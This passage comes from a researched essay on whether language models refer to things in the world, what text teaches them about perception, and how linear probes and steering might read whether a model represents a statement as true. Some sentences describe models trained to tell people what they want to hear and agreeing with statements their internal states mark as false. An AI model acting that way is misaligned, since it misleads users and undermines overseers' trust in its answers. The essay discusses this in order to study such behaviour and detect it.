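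A pure thinker, which has no senses, may be able to think about arithmetic, but thinking about a particular person arguably requires some causal connection to that person. Without one, it could at most think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics". Chalmers then considers a being that can also read and write but has no other senses. After reading that Obama is from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it could start to think about Obama, as people do about someone they know only from newspapers. Obama himself is part of the reason his name appears in those sentences, so reading them connects the being to him causally.

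Chalmers adapts the Twin Earth thought experiment to show how much what a reader's thoughts refer to depends on the reader's surroundings. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Two physically identical readers, one on each planet, receive the same sentences and process them in the same way. The reader on Earth thinks about H₂O, while the other thinks about the local liquid. If that is right, nobody could tell which liquid a reader's states are about by examining those states alone.

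Chalmers accepts that text has limits. A being without colour vision could use "red" knowledgeably, but would understand it only partly and rely on other people for the rest. A being with only text could not pick out an object by perceiving it and thinking "that one", but it could borrow the reference from someone who can. If a user writes "That person is hungry", the being can reply about "that person", meaning whomever the user meant.

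Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses is not enough to rule out thought, or thought about things in the world. He does not claim that language models think, and none of this establishes that they do. There are other objections, for instance that thought requires consciousness or biology.

### Five senses of grounding

Writers use "grounding" for several relations, and a system can have one without another. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

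| Sense of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A thing or property in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and a visual representation of a pitch |
| Relational | Other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | A shared understanding between speakers | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
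| Epistemic | Information in a knowledge base | A medical program looking up a rule about a symptom |

The sceptical arguments are about referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the other relations cannot supply it, because they connect representations to other representations. Linking "football" to a visual representation of a pitch doesn't explain what makes the visual representation about pitches. They object to Harnad's solution for the same reason. They allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

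One account of referential grounding, drawn from philosophical theories of how mental states get their content, has two requirements. First, the state must have a causal-informational relation to the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Second, the system must use the state for the information it carries.

The other requirement is that selection or learning gave the state the function of carrying this information. Philosophers call theories with this requirement teleosemantic. The usual comparison is with hearts. Their function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which explains why there are hearts today.

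Functions matter here because they make error possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges and also to certain drawings that only suggest the edges of a triangle. If what the neurons indicate depended only on what causes them to respond, one could say that they indicate "an edge or a drawing that suggests one", and they would never be wrong. But if evolution selected them for detecting edges, their response to the drawing is a mistake.

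Goldstein and Levinstein think training a language model is similar enough to natural selection to provide a standard for success and failure, since both processes favour whatever works. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, but they consider this difference unimportant.

### From cats to activations

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model can meet the causal requirement indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model's states. The model's states are less directly connected to cats than those of someone looking at one, but a causal theory of representation need not require direct contact.

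Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a state can be about something that did not cause it. In an example they take from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer and also causes a storm. The barometer represents the storm, although neither causes the other. They add that people depend on indirect connections too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

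The weakness of this reply is that causal chains are easy to find. Keyboards, spelling conventions and writers' moods also affect text about cats, and a model's states may carry information about all of these. A causal chain from cats to a state therefore does not explain why the state is about cats rather than about how people write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that finding causal relations is the easy part of their argument. The harder part is showing that training gives a state the function of carrying information about something beyond the text.

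### Truth as a standard of correctness

The first stage of training, pre-training, rewards a model for predicting the next token. Suppose the training data include a forum post that wrongly gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago. A model that assigns a high probability to "Chicago" at that point scores well in pre-training, although the sentence is false. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) points out more generally that pre-training alone may not make truth the standard of correctness for a model's states, while later training for truthfulness could. This is separate from whether the states are connected to Obama. Even if they are, their function might be to predict what people write about him rather than to get the facts right.

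Coelho Mollo and Millière base an argument on post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model for use as an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred ones more probable. Suppose these people always prefer the more accurate response. Training then favours internal states that help the model produce accurate text, and on a teleosemantic theory these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. Just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, a state can have the function of tracking where Obama was born even if it leads the model to wrongly answer "Chicago".

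Real judges reward helpfulness and harmlessness as well as accuracy, and they can judge accuracy only by what they know or look up. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, as an initial reason for scepticism, that this stage trains models to tell people what they want to hear. If judges consistently share a misconception, training will reward the model for repeating it. One could then say that the model's states have the function of pleasing judges. The case that the states have the function of tracking facts is stronger if the judges checked the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects in which the training emphasised accuracy, and users rarely know which subjects those were.

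The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively minor procedure, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Models owe most of their impressive abilities to pre-training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output has meaning doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Many simple organisms have states that represent their surroundings, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states.

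Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough. People can word the same fact in very many ways, so a model that tracks the fact can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises every wording. Training may therefore favour states that track facts. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed when researchers edited its internal representation of the board. But Othello has explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces, positions and legal moves, while ordinary text is open-ended and follows few rigid rules. They expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains, so the Othello result does not settle whether pre-training is enough in the case of Obama's birthplace.

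The emphasis on history implies that two identical models can differ in whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would compute the same activations from the same prompts, and every probe would give the same readings. They accept that its states would still be about nothing, because no training selected them. If so, probes and causal interventions can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but an observer would also need to know how the model was trained to say what the state is about. Both models would be right equally often on the same questions, so an observer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the trained one.

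### Why a camera or a body is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need images or a robot body to be connected to the world, since text and the right training can be enough. They also argue that neither images nor a body is sufficient to make that connection.

They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. This training links words to images, which is sensorimotor grounding. But it rewards only correct matches, and they doubt that this gives CLIP's states the function of representing anything beyond the images and captions. Their doubt is open to challenge, because which caption fits a photograph depends on what was in front of the camera, much as the legal moves in Othello depend on the board. If predicting moves can give a state the function of tracking the board, it is not obvious why matching captions could not give a state the function of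 tracking objects.

Other systems attach a vision network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. This adds nothing to whatever referential grounding the language model already had. The same is true of SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps, because the robot's successes and failures in a real room never change the language model. By contrast, developers trained RT-2, another robot system, to turn images and instructions into successful actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training could give RT-2's states new functions that concern physical objects.

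These conclusions are about what makes a state refer to something, so images can still be important as evidence. A vision network attached to a fixed language model may add nothing to the model's referential grounding, but it can still supply information about a patient's lungs that the model could not get any other way.

### Referential profiles

The accounts so far treat reference as a link between a representation and a thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that this picture is too simple, even for people. Two people can talk about Paris even if one remembers a childhood trip and the other has only seen a map. Neither can inspect the other's thoughts, so each infers that they mean the same city from how the other uses the name, answers questions and accepts corrections.

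Rhee calls the organised set of abilities behind such use a referential profile. A profile for "Paris" includes telling the French capital from Paris, Texas, connecting it with the Louvre and not with Berlin, and recognising that "Paris is the capital of Germany" needs correcting. A model needs different parts of the profile in different contexts, such as completing "The Louvre is located in" and completing a sentence about the Texan town.

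People build profiles partly from perception and memory, but a language model can get them only from text by people who have visited, described and argued about Paris, so Rhee calls any reference the model has derivative. The profile would be spread over many weights rather than located in a single neuron or number, and the context would determine which parts show up in the activations. Rhee also thinks that a connection has to occur many times in varied contexts before training makes it stable.

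This suggests that reference can come in degrees. Someone who knows only that Paris has the Eiffel Tower has a thin profile of the city, which can grow. A model may have a rich profile of Obama and a thin one of a local councillor who appears in two news reports. One could test this by asking it to distinguish the councillor from people with the same name, or to keep track of him through a long conversation. The low accuracy that Cheang and colleagues found for unpopular subjects would fit with thin profiles, though it measures accuracy, not reference.

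Profiles do not remove the sceptic's objection. An octopus that the islanders never detected would pass all these tests, and the sceptic would say that it had only learned more relations between words. Rhee answers that these relations are not arbitrary, because people's dealings with the real Paris produced them. This answer relies on the causal chain again, but Rhee adds a description of what the model would have to inherit through it, and treats the evidence from inside models as indirect.

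There may be no definite answer for language models. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that these systems differ so much from familiar minds that existing concepts do not determine how to describe them, but they set it aside for lack of space.

### The birthplace, the banana and the missing X-ray

The case for reference is strongest for Obama's birthplace. A great deal of text about Obama traces back to him through reporters and officials, and developers have reason to reward accurate answers about well-known people. The views of Chalmers, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Coelho Mollo and Millière all allow a text-trained model to have states about him.

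But finding that the state is about Obama gives an observer no reason to prefer "Honolulu" to "Chicago". Both answers are about him, so the observer is no more likely to find this if the answer is true than if it is false. The finding would support the answer only if the observer also knew something else, such as how often states of this kind lead to true answers about birthplaces.

The causal chain from bananas to a model's states runs through people who have looked at bananas. If Chalmers is right, a model without anything like colour experience only partly grasps "yellow", but that does not make "ripe bananas are yellow" less likely to be true. A person blind from birth can know that ripe bananas are yellow from what others have told them. The limits of text matter more for claims that depend on differences people seldom describe, such as the exact shade of a banana a day before it is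 ripe.

The X-ray case shows most clearly that a model can refer to something without having evidence about it. A model can have states about pneumonia for the same reasons it can have states about uranium. If the user writes "What does this X-ray show?" and forgets to attach the file, the model can also borrow the user's reference, as in Chalmers's example of the hungry person. Its reply, "This patient has pneumonia", can then be about the right patient, and true or false depending on that patient's lungs. But the reply is still a guess, because the model has received no information from those lungs.

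Attaching the X-ray lets the model's answer differ between a sick patient and a healthy one, even if it doesn't improve the model's grasp of what pneumonia is. The answer should be judged by how reliably it varies with the patient's condition, even if the sceptics are right that the model's states are not about anything. People learned to use barometers without settling whether a barometer represents a storm. They needed to know how often storms came after the reading fell and how often they came when it had not fallen.

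## How much text teaches about the perceivable world

What a model has learned from text is useful to the extent that what people write varies with how things are, just as a barometer is useful because its reading varies with the weather. Writing varies with the facts more for some subjects than for others. People often write about which country a city is in, but they rarely mention where their elbows are when they hold their hands behind their back.

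### How regularities in the world get into text

People who have seen bananas write that the green ones need a few more days and the brown ones are good for baking. A model trained to predict such sentences makes fewer errors if its internal states for bananas vary with ripeness as the sentences do. This works without anyone writing a list of colour facts, and the model can combine what many people wrote separately.

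Training on text alone also sets a limit. Let $W$ be some feature of the world, $T$ the training text and $M$ the trained model. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the model's only connection to $W$ runs through $T$, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(W;M) \le I(W;T).$$

So the model can't carry more information about bananas than the text did. We need experiments to find out how close it comes to this limit.

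Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022, is a miniature version of the process, with lists of moves in place of text and the board in place of the world. At first only flexible probes recovered the board well, so the probes, rather than the model, might have been computing it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues made that much less likely by showing that simple linear probes also succeed if they classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Othello is still a favourable case, since a list of moves determines the whole board, while text leaves out most of what is true of the world.

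Also in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for real geography. They gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from its activations. The probes also worked for places they had not been trained on, and other probes predicted dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so a model can recover a rough map from text.

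A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the map, and a model can predict well without an accurate map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always predicted legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets that don't exist, and the models performed poorly when given detours.

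### Similarity judgments about sounds, colours and tastes

Researchers can also test what models have learned about perception by asking them for the same judgments that psychologists ask people for. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had three now-old OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate how similar two stimuli are. The models received the stimuli as text, such as the frequency of a tone or the hex code of a colour, which is six characters that web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human ratings.

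| What the ratings are about | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Four of the six modalities concern hearing, and none concerns touch or smell. Some of the lower correlations may reflect disagreement among people. When Marjieh and colleagues compared one half of the human raters with the other, the correlation was 0.95 for pitch but only 0.63 for consonants, so GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants is close to the level of agreement between people.

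The models' pitch ratings also shared some of the finer structure of human ratings. Western listeners tend to hear tones an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also peaked at an octave. The researchers had newly collected the human pitch data, so the models could not have memorised them. The correlations stayed high even after the researchers shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched the notes in a standard table.

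Similar colours tend to have similar hex codes, so the researchers tested whether the model was only doing arithmetic on the codes by replacing each one with the nearest standard colour name. GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. With images of the colours it was 0.77, so seeing the colours gave GPT-4 no advantage over reading their names. Even with lists of words that people associate with each colour, the correlation was 0.53. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that the lead came from better training on text.

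GPT-4 did less well at naming colours. People and models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical sorting, GPT-4 agreed with English speakers at 0.59. English speakers in separate experiments agreed with each other at 0.73 to 0.75. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most common choice for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people. But when the prompt was in Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue (*golubój*) from darker blue (*sínij*), as Russian speakers do. Text may convey which colours are alike better than it conveys the boundaries between them.

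### Associations between colours and words

People also associate colours with words for things that have no colour, such as "justice". In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 colours, again given as hex codes, with each of 70 concepts, including fruits, animals, emotions and values. They compared its ratings with those of 720 students who had seen the colours on a screen. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with the students' and matched them better than those of earlier systems built to estimate such associations from images. The researchers also used the ratings to choose colours for charts. People could interpret the charts based on GPT-4's ratings, in some cases better than those based on human ratings.

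People seldom write down obvious colours, but a model may learn fine colour associations from the code of web pages. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this code contains hex codes, which specify colours, next to ordinary text about the page's subject. A page about the sea may therefore link the word "sea" to precise shades that its author never described. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its results alone can't show how much it learned from text.

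These ratings are evidence about people's associations. The associations for a banana largely follow the colour of the fruit. Justice has no colour to follow, so a model that matches people's ratings of it perfectly has learned only what people associate with it.

Colour and pitch may also be unusually easy to learn about from text, because people have numerical scales for them. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues had text-only models rate words on many features. According to Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, the models matched people's ratings best on features unrelated to sensing or moving, and fell short on sensory and motor ones. This is compatible with the results for pitch, because a model can learn how a single scale works without learning much about how people experience a particular thing through their senses and movements.

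### Whether training on images helps

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on images fills these gaps. They used 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer from experience. One question is which fruit has the roughest skin (persimmon, banana, pear or pineapple), and another is whether frying or steaming fish is louder. The questions come without images, so text-only models can answer them too.

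The most informative comparison is between a text model and a vision-language model built from it. In four such pairs, adding vision raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, or 2.32 on average. The best model overall, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. The researchers also used it to suggest candidate questions, which may have affected its score. Newer models would probably do better.

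Nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions. But many of these questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out which way the opening of a "7" faces after a rotation, so a model could fail them even if it had learned what colour things are. Visual training seemed to help in part of a second test, which measured whether the numbers for a word like "small" were closer to those for "little" than to those for "big". CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scored highest on visual words, at 75%, while BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest overall, at 72%.

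Other studies have found larger benefits from images. Mukherjee and colleagues cite two in which models trained on both text and images matched human concepts better than text-only models did. The effect of adding vision may therefore depend on how training uses the images and what the test measures. All these studies concern general knowledge that a model retains from training, not what it can learn from an image supplied with a question.

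### What people born blind know about colour and animals

People who have been blind from birth also have to learn about colour from what others say. Experiments by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group suggest that they can understand it in some depth. This is nearly the opposite of a common intuition, suggested by the philosopher John Locke's views, which Bedny describes in a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021). According to that intuition, a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow, but only as an arbitrary fact, without understanding colour in any depth.

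*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people. According to *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), the blind and sighted participants agreed closely on the size, shape and skin texture of animals, but much less on their colour. The lower agreement on colour is surprising if blind people learn mainly by remembering descriptions, because "crows are black" is easy to remember. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people rely more on inference. Someone who knows that crows are birds can infer that they have feathers, but not that they are black.

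People born blind know how colour works. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) adds that they knew cars can be any colour. Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society explains that they could also apply this understanding to kinds of object that were new to them. Some people born blind also judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, and their judgments yield the usual colour wheel.

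Researchers dispute how much of this comes from patterns in language. Anceresi and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis in which word statistics predicted both groups' judgments of animals, though less well for colour than for shape. For colour, the statistics predicted only the blind group's judgments. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that sighted people's language is a poor source for the typical colours of animals. Both would make sense if sighted people's language contains a weak signal about animal colours and blind people have no better source.

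Ostarek and Bottini suggest that knowledge also depends on what is worth learning. Blind people know more about the colours of fruit than of animals, and a fruit's colour has practical consequences, since a green banana isn't ripe. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

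Blind people are only a partial model for a system trained on text, because they have other senses. Ostarek and Bottini give the example of "glimmer". Things that glimmer are usually smooth, so a blind person can connect the word to touch. Someone who has handled, peeled and eaten bananas can also connect the word "yellow" to those experiences. A text-only model has no such experience, although it has processed far more text than any person could read.

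Colour is the best test of what language can do alone, since only sight detects it. A blind person might still connect it to another sense, like the man Locke described who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Brain imaging suggests that blind people don't usually understand colour this way. In studies that Ostarek and Bottini review, the similarity of colours was reflected in a visual area of the brain in sighted people, but in areas associated with language or abstract knowledge in blind people. So it seems possible to know about colour without anything like seeing, at least for someone who has learned language while living in the world.

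Knowledge of the visible world may take longer to acquire without sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted children with equally large vocabularies. Some associations also seem weaker without sight. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

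### Whether text models and image models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, a sufficiently capable text model would represent the visible world in much the same way as a model trained on images.

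The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers take $n$ images with captions, and pass the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ images whose activations are closest to those of image $i$, and the $k$ captions whose activations are closest to those of caption $i$. The score is the average share of items that appear in both sets,

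$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

If three of the car's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the car contributes 0.3. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, and found that language models with better language performance scored higher on this measure.

Wang and colleagues showed that a prompt can raise this score. They gave captions to Qwen3-32B, a model trained only on text, with an instruction to "see" or "hear" the scene, and averaged its activations while it continued the text. The instruction to see made the captions' neighbours more like those in a vision model and less like those in an audio model, and the instruction to hear did the reverse. Without either instruction, the neighbours of one caption naming a fried-rice dish included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka. With the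 instruction to see, Qwen described the ingredients, and the neighbours were other dishes.

Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the effect depended on appropriate details. The instruction also raised a smaller model's accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions about images described to it only in captions. A text-only model evidently has some knowledge of how things look that it doesn't always use. The experiment also shows that a model's activations can resemble those of an image model without an image.

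Two 2026 studies found the evidence for convergence weaker than it had seemed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, were concerned about similarity that arises by chance. On some measures, models that use more numbers per item look more alike even if their activations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They then rescaled the real score,

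$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data seldom exceed. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a model's language performance and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

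*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much even the agreement about neighbours means. A set of 1,024 images may contain only a few cars, so the vision model and the language model will both treat those cars as neighbours because nothing else is closer. With millions of images, the vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model can match its caption to one about the same make.

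Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set. The score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is less than one shared neighbour in a hundred but still far above chance. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so the drop wasn't just a result of the test getting harder. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be agreement about broad categories.

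Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried longer captions, but agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all pairs of items by similarity, it levelled off at 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. However, a language model wrote the captions and may have left out the same kinds of detail at any length. Within single categories, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, which is some evidence against the idea that language and vision models share only coarse structure.

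The expected increase in similarity between language and vision models as language models become more capable has also slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests showed no further increase in similarity to the vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures of ordinary language prediction and common sense. A text model's activations may therefore be a good guide to what kind of thing a caption describes, but there is little evidence that they contain everything a picture would show.

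### What text covers well and what it cannot supply

Text is a good source for lasting facts that many people describe and that affect what else they write, such as the locations of cities, the similarity of colours and the relations between musical notes. It is a weaker source for details that people take for granted or have no common words for, such as positions of the body. A text-trained model's claim about how something looks therefore deserves more trust when sighted people would have had a reason to mention the fact. The claim that green bananas aren't ripe, for example, deserves more trust than a claim about the colour of an obscure animal.

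Present-particular claims have a different problem. Suppose 100 patients send a model the same question, "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?", and all forget to attach the file. Thirty of them have pneumonia. At best, training could teach the model that about 30% of the people who ask this question have the disease. The model cannot tell which thirty, because its input is the same for all of them. If it generates answers partly at random, the answers will differ, but the differences will be unrelated to which patients have pneumonia.

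More training text could make the 30% more accurate, and better internal representations of pneumonia could make the answers more detailed. Neither would make a sick patient more likely than a healthy one to get the answer "yes".

Text can still carry the missing fact if someone with access to it writes it down. If a patient pastes in a radiologist's report on the X-ray, the condition of the patient's lungs has affected the words of the report, which affect the model's activations. The model can then give different answers for sick and healthy patients without processing an image, and its answer can be about as reliable as the report.

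## Reading from inside whether a statement is represented as true

A model that has learned from text where Obama was born may process "Obama was born in Honolulu" differently from "Obama was born in Chicago". If true and false statements differ in the same way across many subjects, a probe could learn to detect the difference. An observer could then apply the probe to statements that nobody has checked. This could be useful because a model trained to please its users, for instance, might agree with a statement that its activations represent as false.

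### Training a truth probe

Researchers first collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) add that the model should be likely to know the answers too. This rules out contested claims about economics, philosophy or the future, although these are often the ones people most want to ask about.

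The researchers then run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer and one token. They usually choose the last token, because activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the words that follow. The best layer varies. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers, as expected if the model evaluates "A and B" only after evaluating each part. Researchers who try many layers and keep the best one need to run the final test on new statements, or a lucky choice of layer will inflate the score.

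A common kind of probe is logistic regression,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one weight for each number in the list, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The result looks like a probability, but it deserves to be treated as one only if about 80% of the statements that score 0.8 are in fact true.

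The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark used, is simpler still. It takes the average activations for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The score of a new statement is $\theta \cdot h$. Researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of its training.

Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. The true statements average $(3, 1)$ and the false ones $(1, 2)$, so the direction is $(2, -1)$. The true average scores $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$ and the false average scores $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new statement with activations $(2.8, 1.0)$ scores $5.6 - 1.0 = 4.6$, which is above the midpoint, and the probe classifies it as true. A logistic probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -2.5$ would give $p = \sigma(2.1)$, or about 0.89.

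Now suppose the true training statements were also familiar, and the false ones were sentences hardly anyone has written. The familiar statements then average $(3, 1)$ and the unfamiliar ones $(1, 2)$, and the direction is still $(2, -1)$. The calculation doesn't show whether this direction separates true from false or familiar from unfamiliar. The table gives invented activations for a model in which only familiarity matters.

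| Statement | True? | Familiar? | Activations | Score | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | (3.1, 0.9) | 5.3 | True |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes | (2.8, 1.0) | 4.6 | True |
| Thimphu is the capital of Bhutan | Yes | No | (1.3, 1.8) | 0.8 | False |
| Thimphu is the capital of Peru | No | No | (0.9, 2.1) | −0.3 | False |

If the test set contains only statements like the ones about Paris and Peru, the probe will be right every time. Testing it on statements left out of training doesn't help if they come from the same lopsided collection. The researchers also need to test it on familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths.

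### Control tasks and steering

Training the same probe on random labels would not reveal the problem in the table, because the activations do encode familiarity. Revealing it requires a control that tests whether the probe is detecting familiarity rather than truth.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve factual knowledge. The researchers gave language models sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between hidden states as it produces symbols. A "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. Linear probes trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence predicted the belief states at the other 4,000 well, and much better than they predicted shuffled or random ones.

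But a model might track only which symbol is likely to come next, so the researchers also compared the results with this simpler explanation's predictions. The two explanations can usually be distinguished, except in a process called Mess3. There, the quantities they describe are linear functions of each other, so any linear probe that finds one also finds the other. Truth and familiarity would also be inseparable in a dataset where they always coincide.

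Even a probe that has found the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, point out that a later layer can map two clearly separated groups of activations to the same output, for instance if its weights are all zero. Researchers therefore follow the probe with steering, a causal intervention that adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

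$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}).$$

In the two-number model, a false statement with activations $(1.2, 1.9)$ scores 0.5. Adding the direction once gives $(3.2, 0.9)$, which scores 5.5. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark applied this idea to real models. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations from the true side to the false side or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" before and after. If the answers systematically get worse, the model was probably using the direction. A shift of the same size in a random direction is a useful comparison because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

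Steering alone does not solve the familiarity problem. A model might judge truth partly by how familiar a statement is, so making a statement seem more familiar would also make the model more likely to answer "True". Steering shows that the model uses the direction, but we also need a set of statements balanced for familiarity to determine what the direction represents.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

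Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four standards for deciding when a state found in this way is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They ask whether a model internally represents sentences as true or false and uses that representation to generate text, and they set aside questions about reference and grounding. They leave open the possibility that language models have no states that meet the standards.

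Accuracy means that the states are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. It is required because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein reject requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data. They consider this too hard to test, since it is difficult to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. Accuracy is tested with a probe on statements with known answers, as already described.

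Accuracy alone has the same problem here as in the toy example, and the problem is harder to remove. Researchers can only use settled facts, which are typically also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one set of accurate probes, published in 2023, failed when they added sentences containing "not".

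Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A statement $s$ and its negation should satisfy

$$p(s) + p(\text{not } s) = 1,$$

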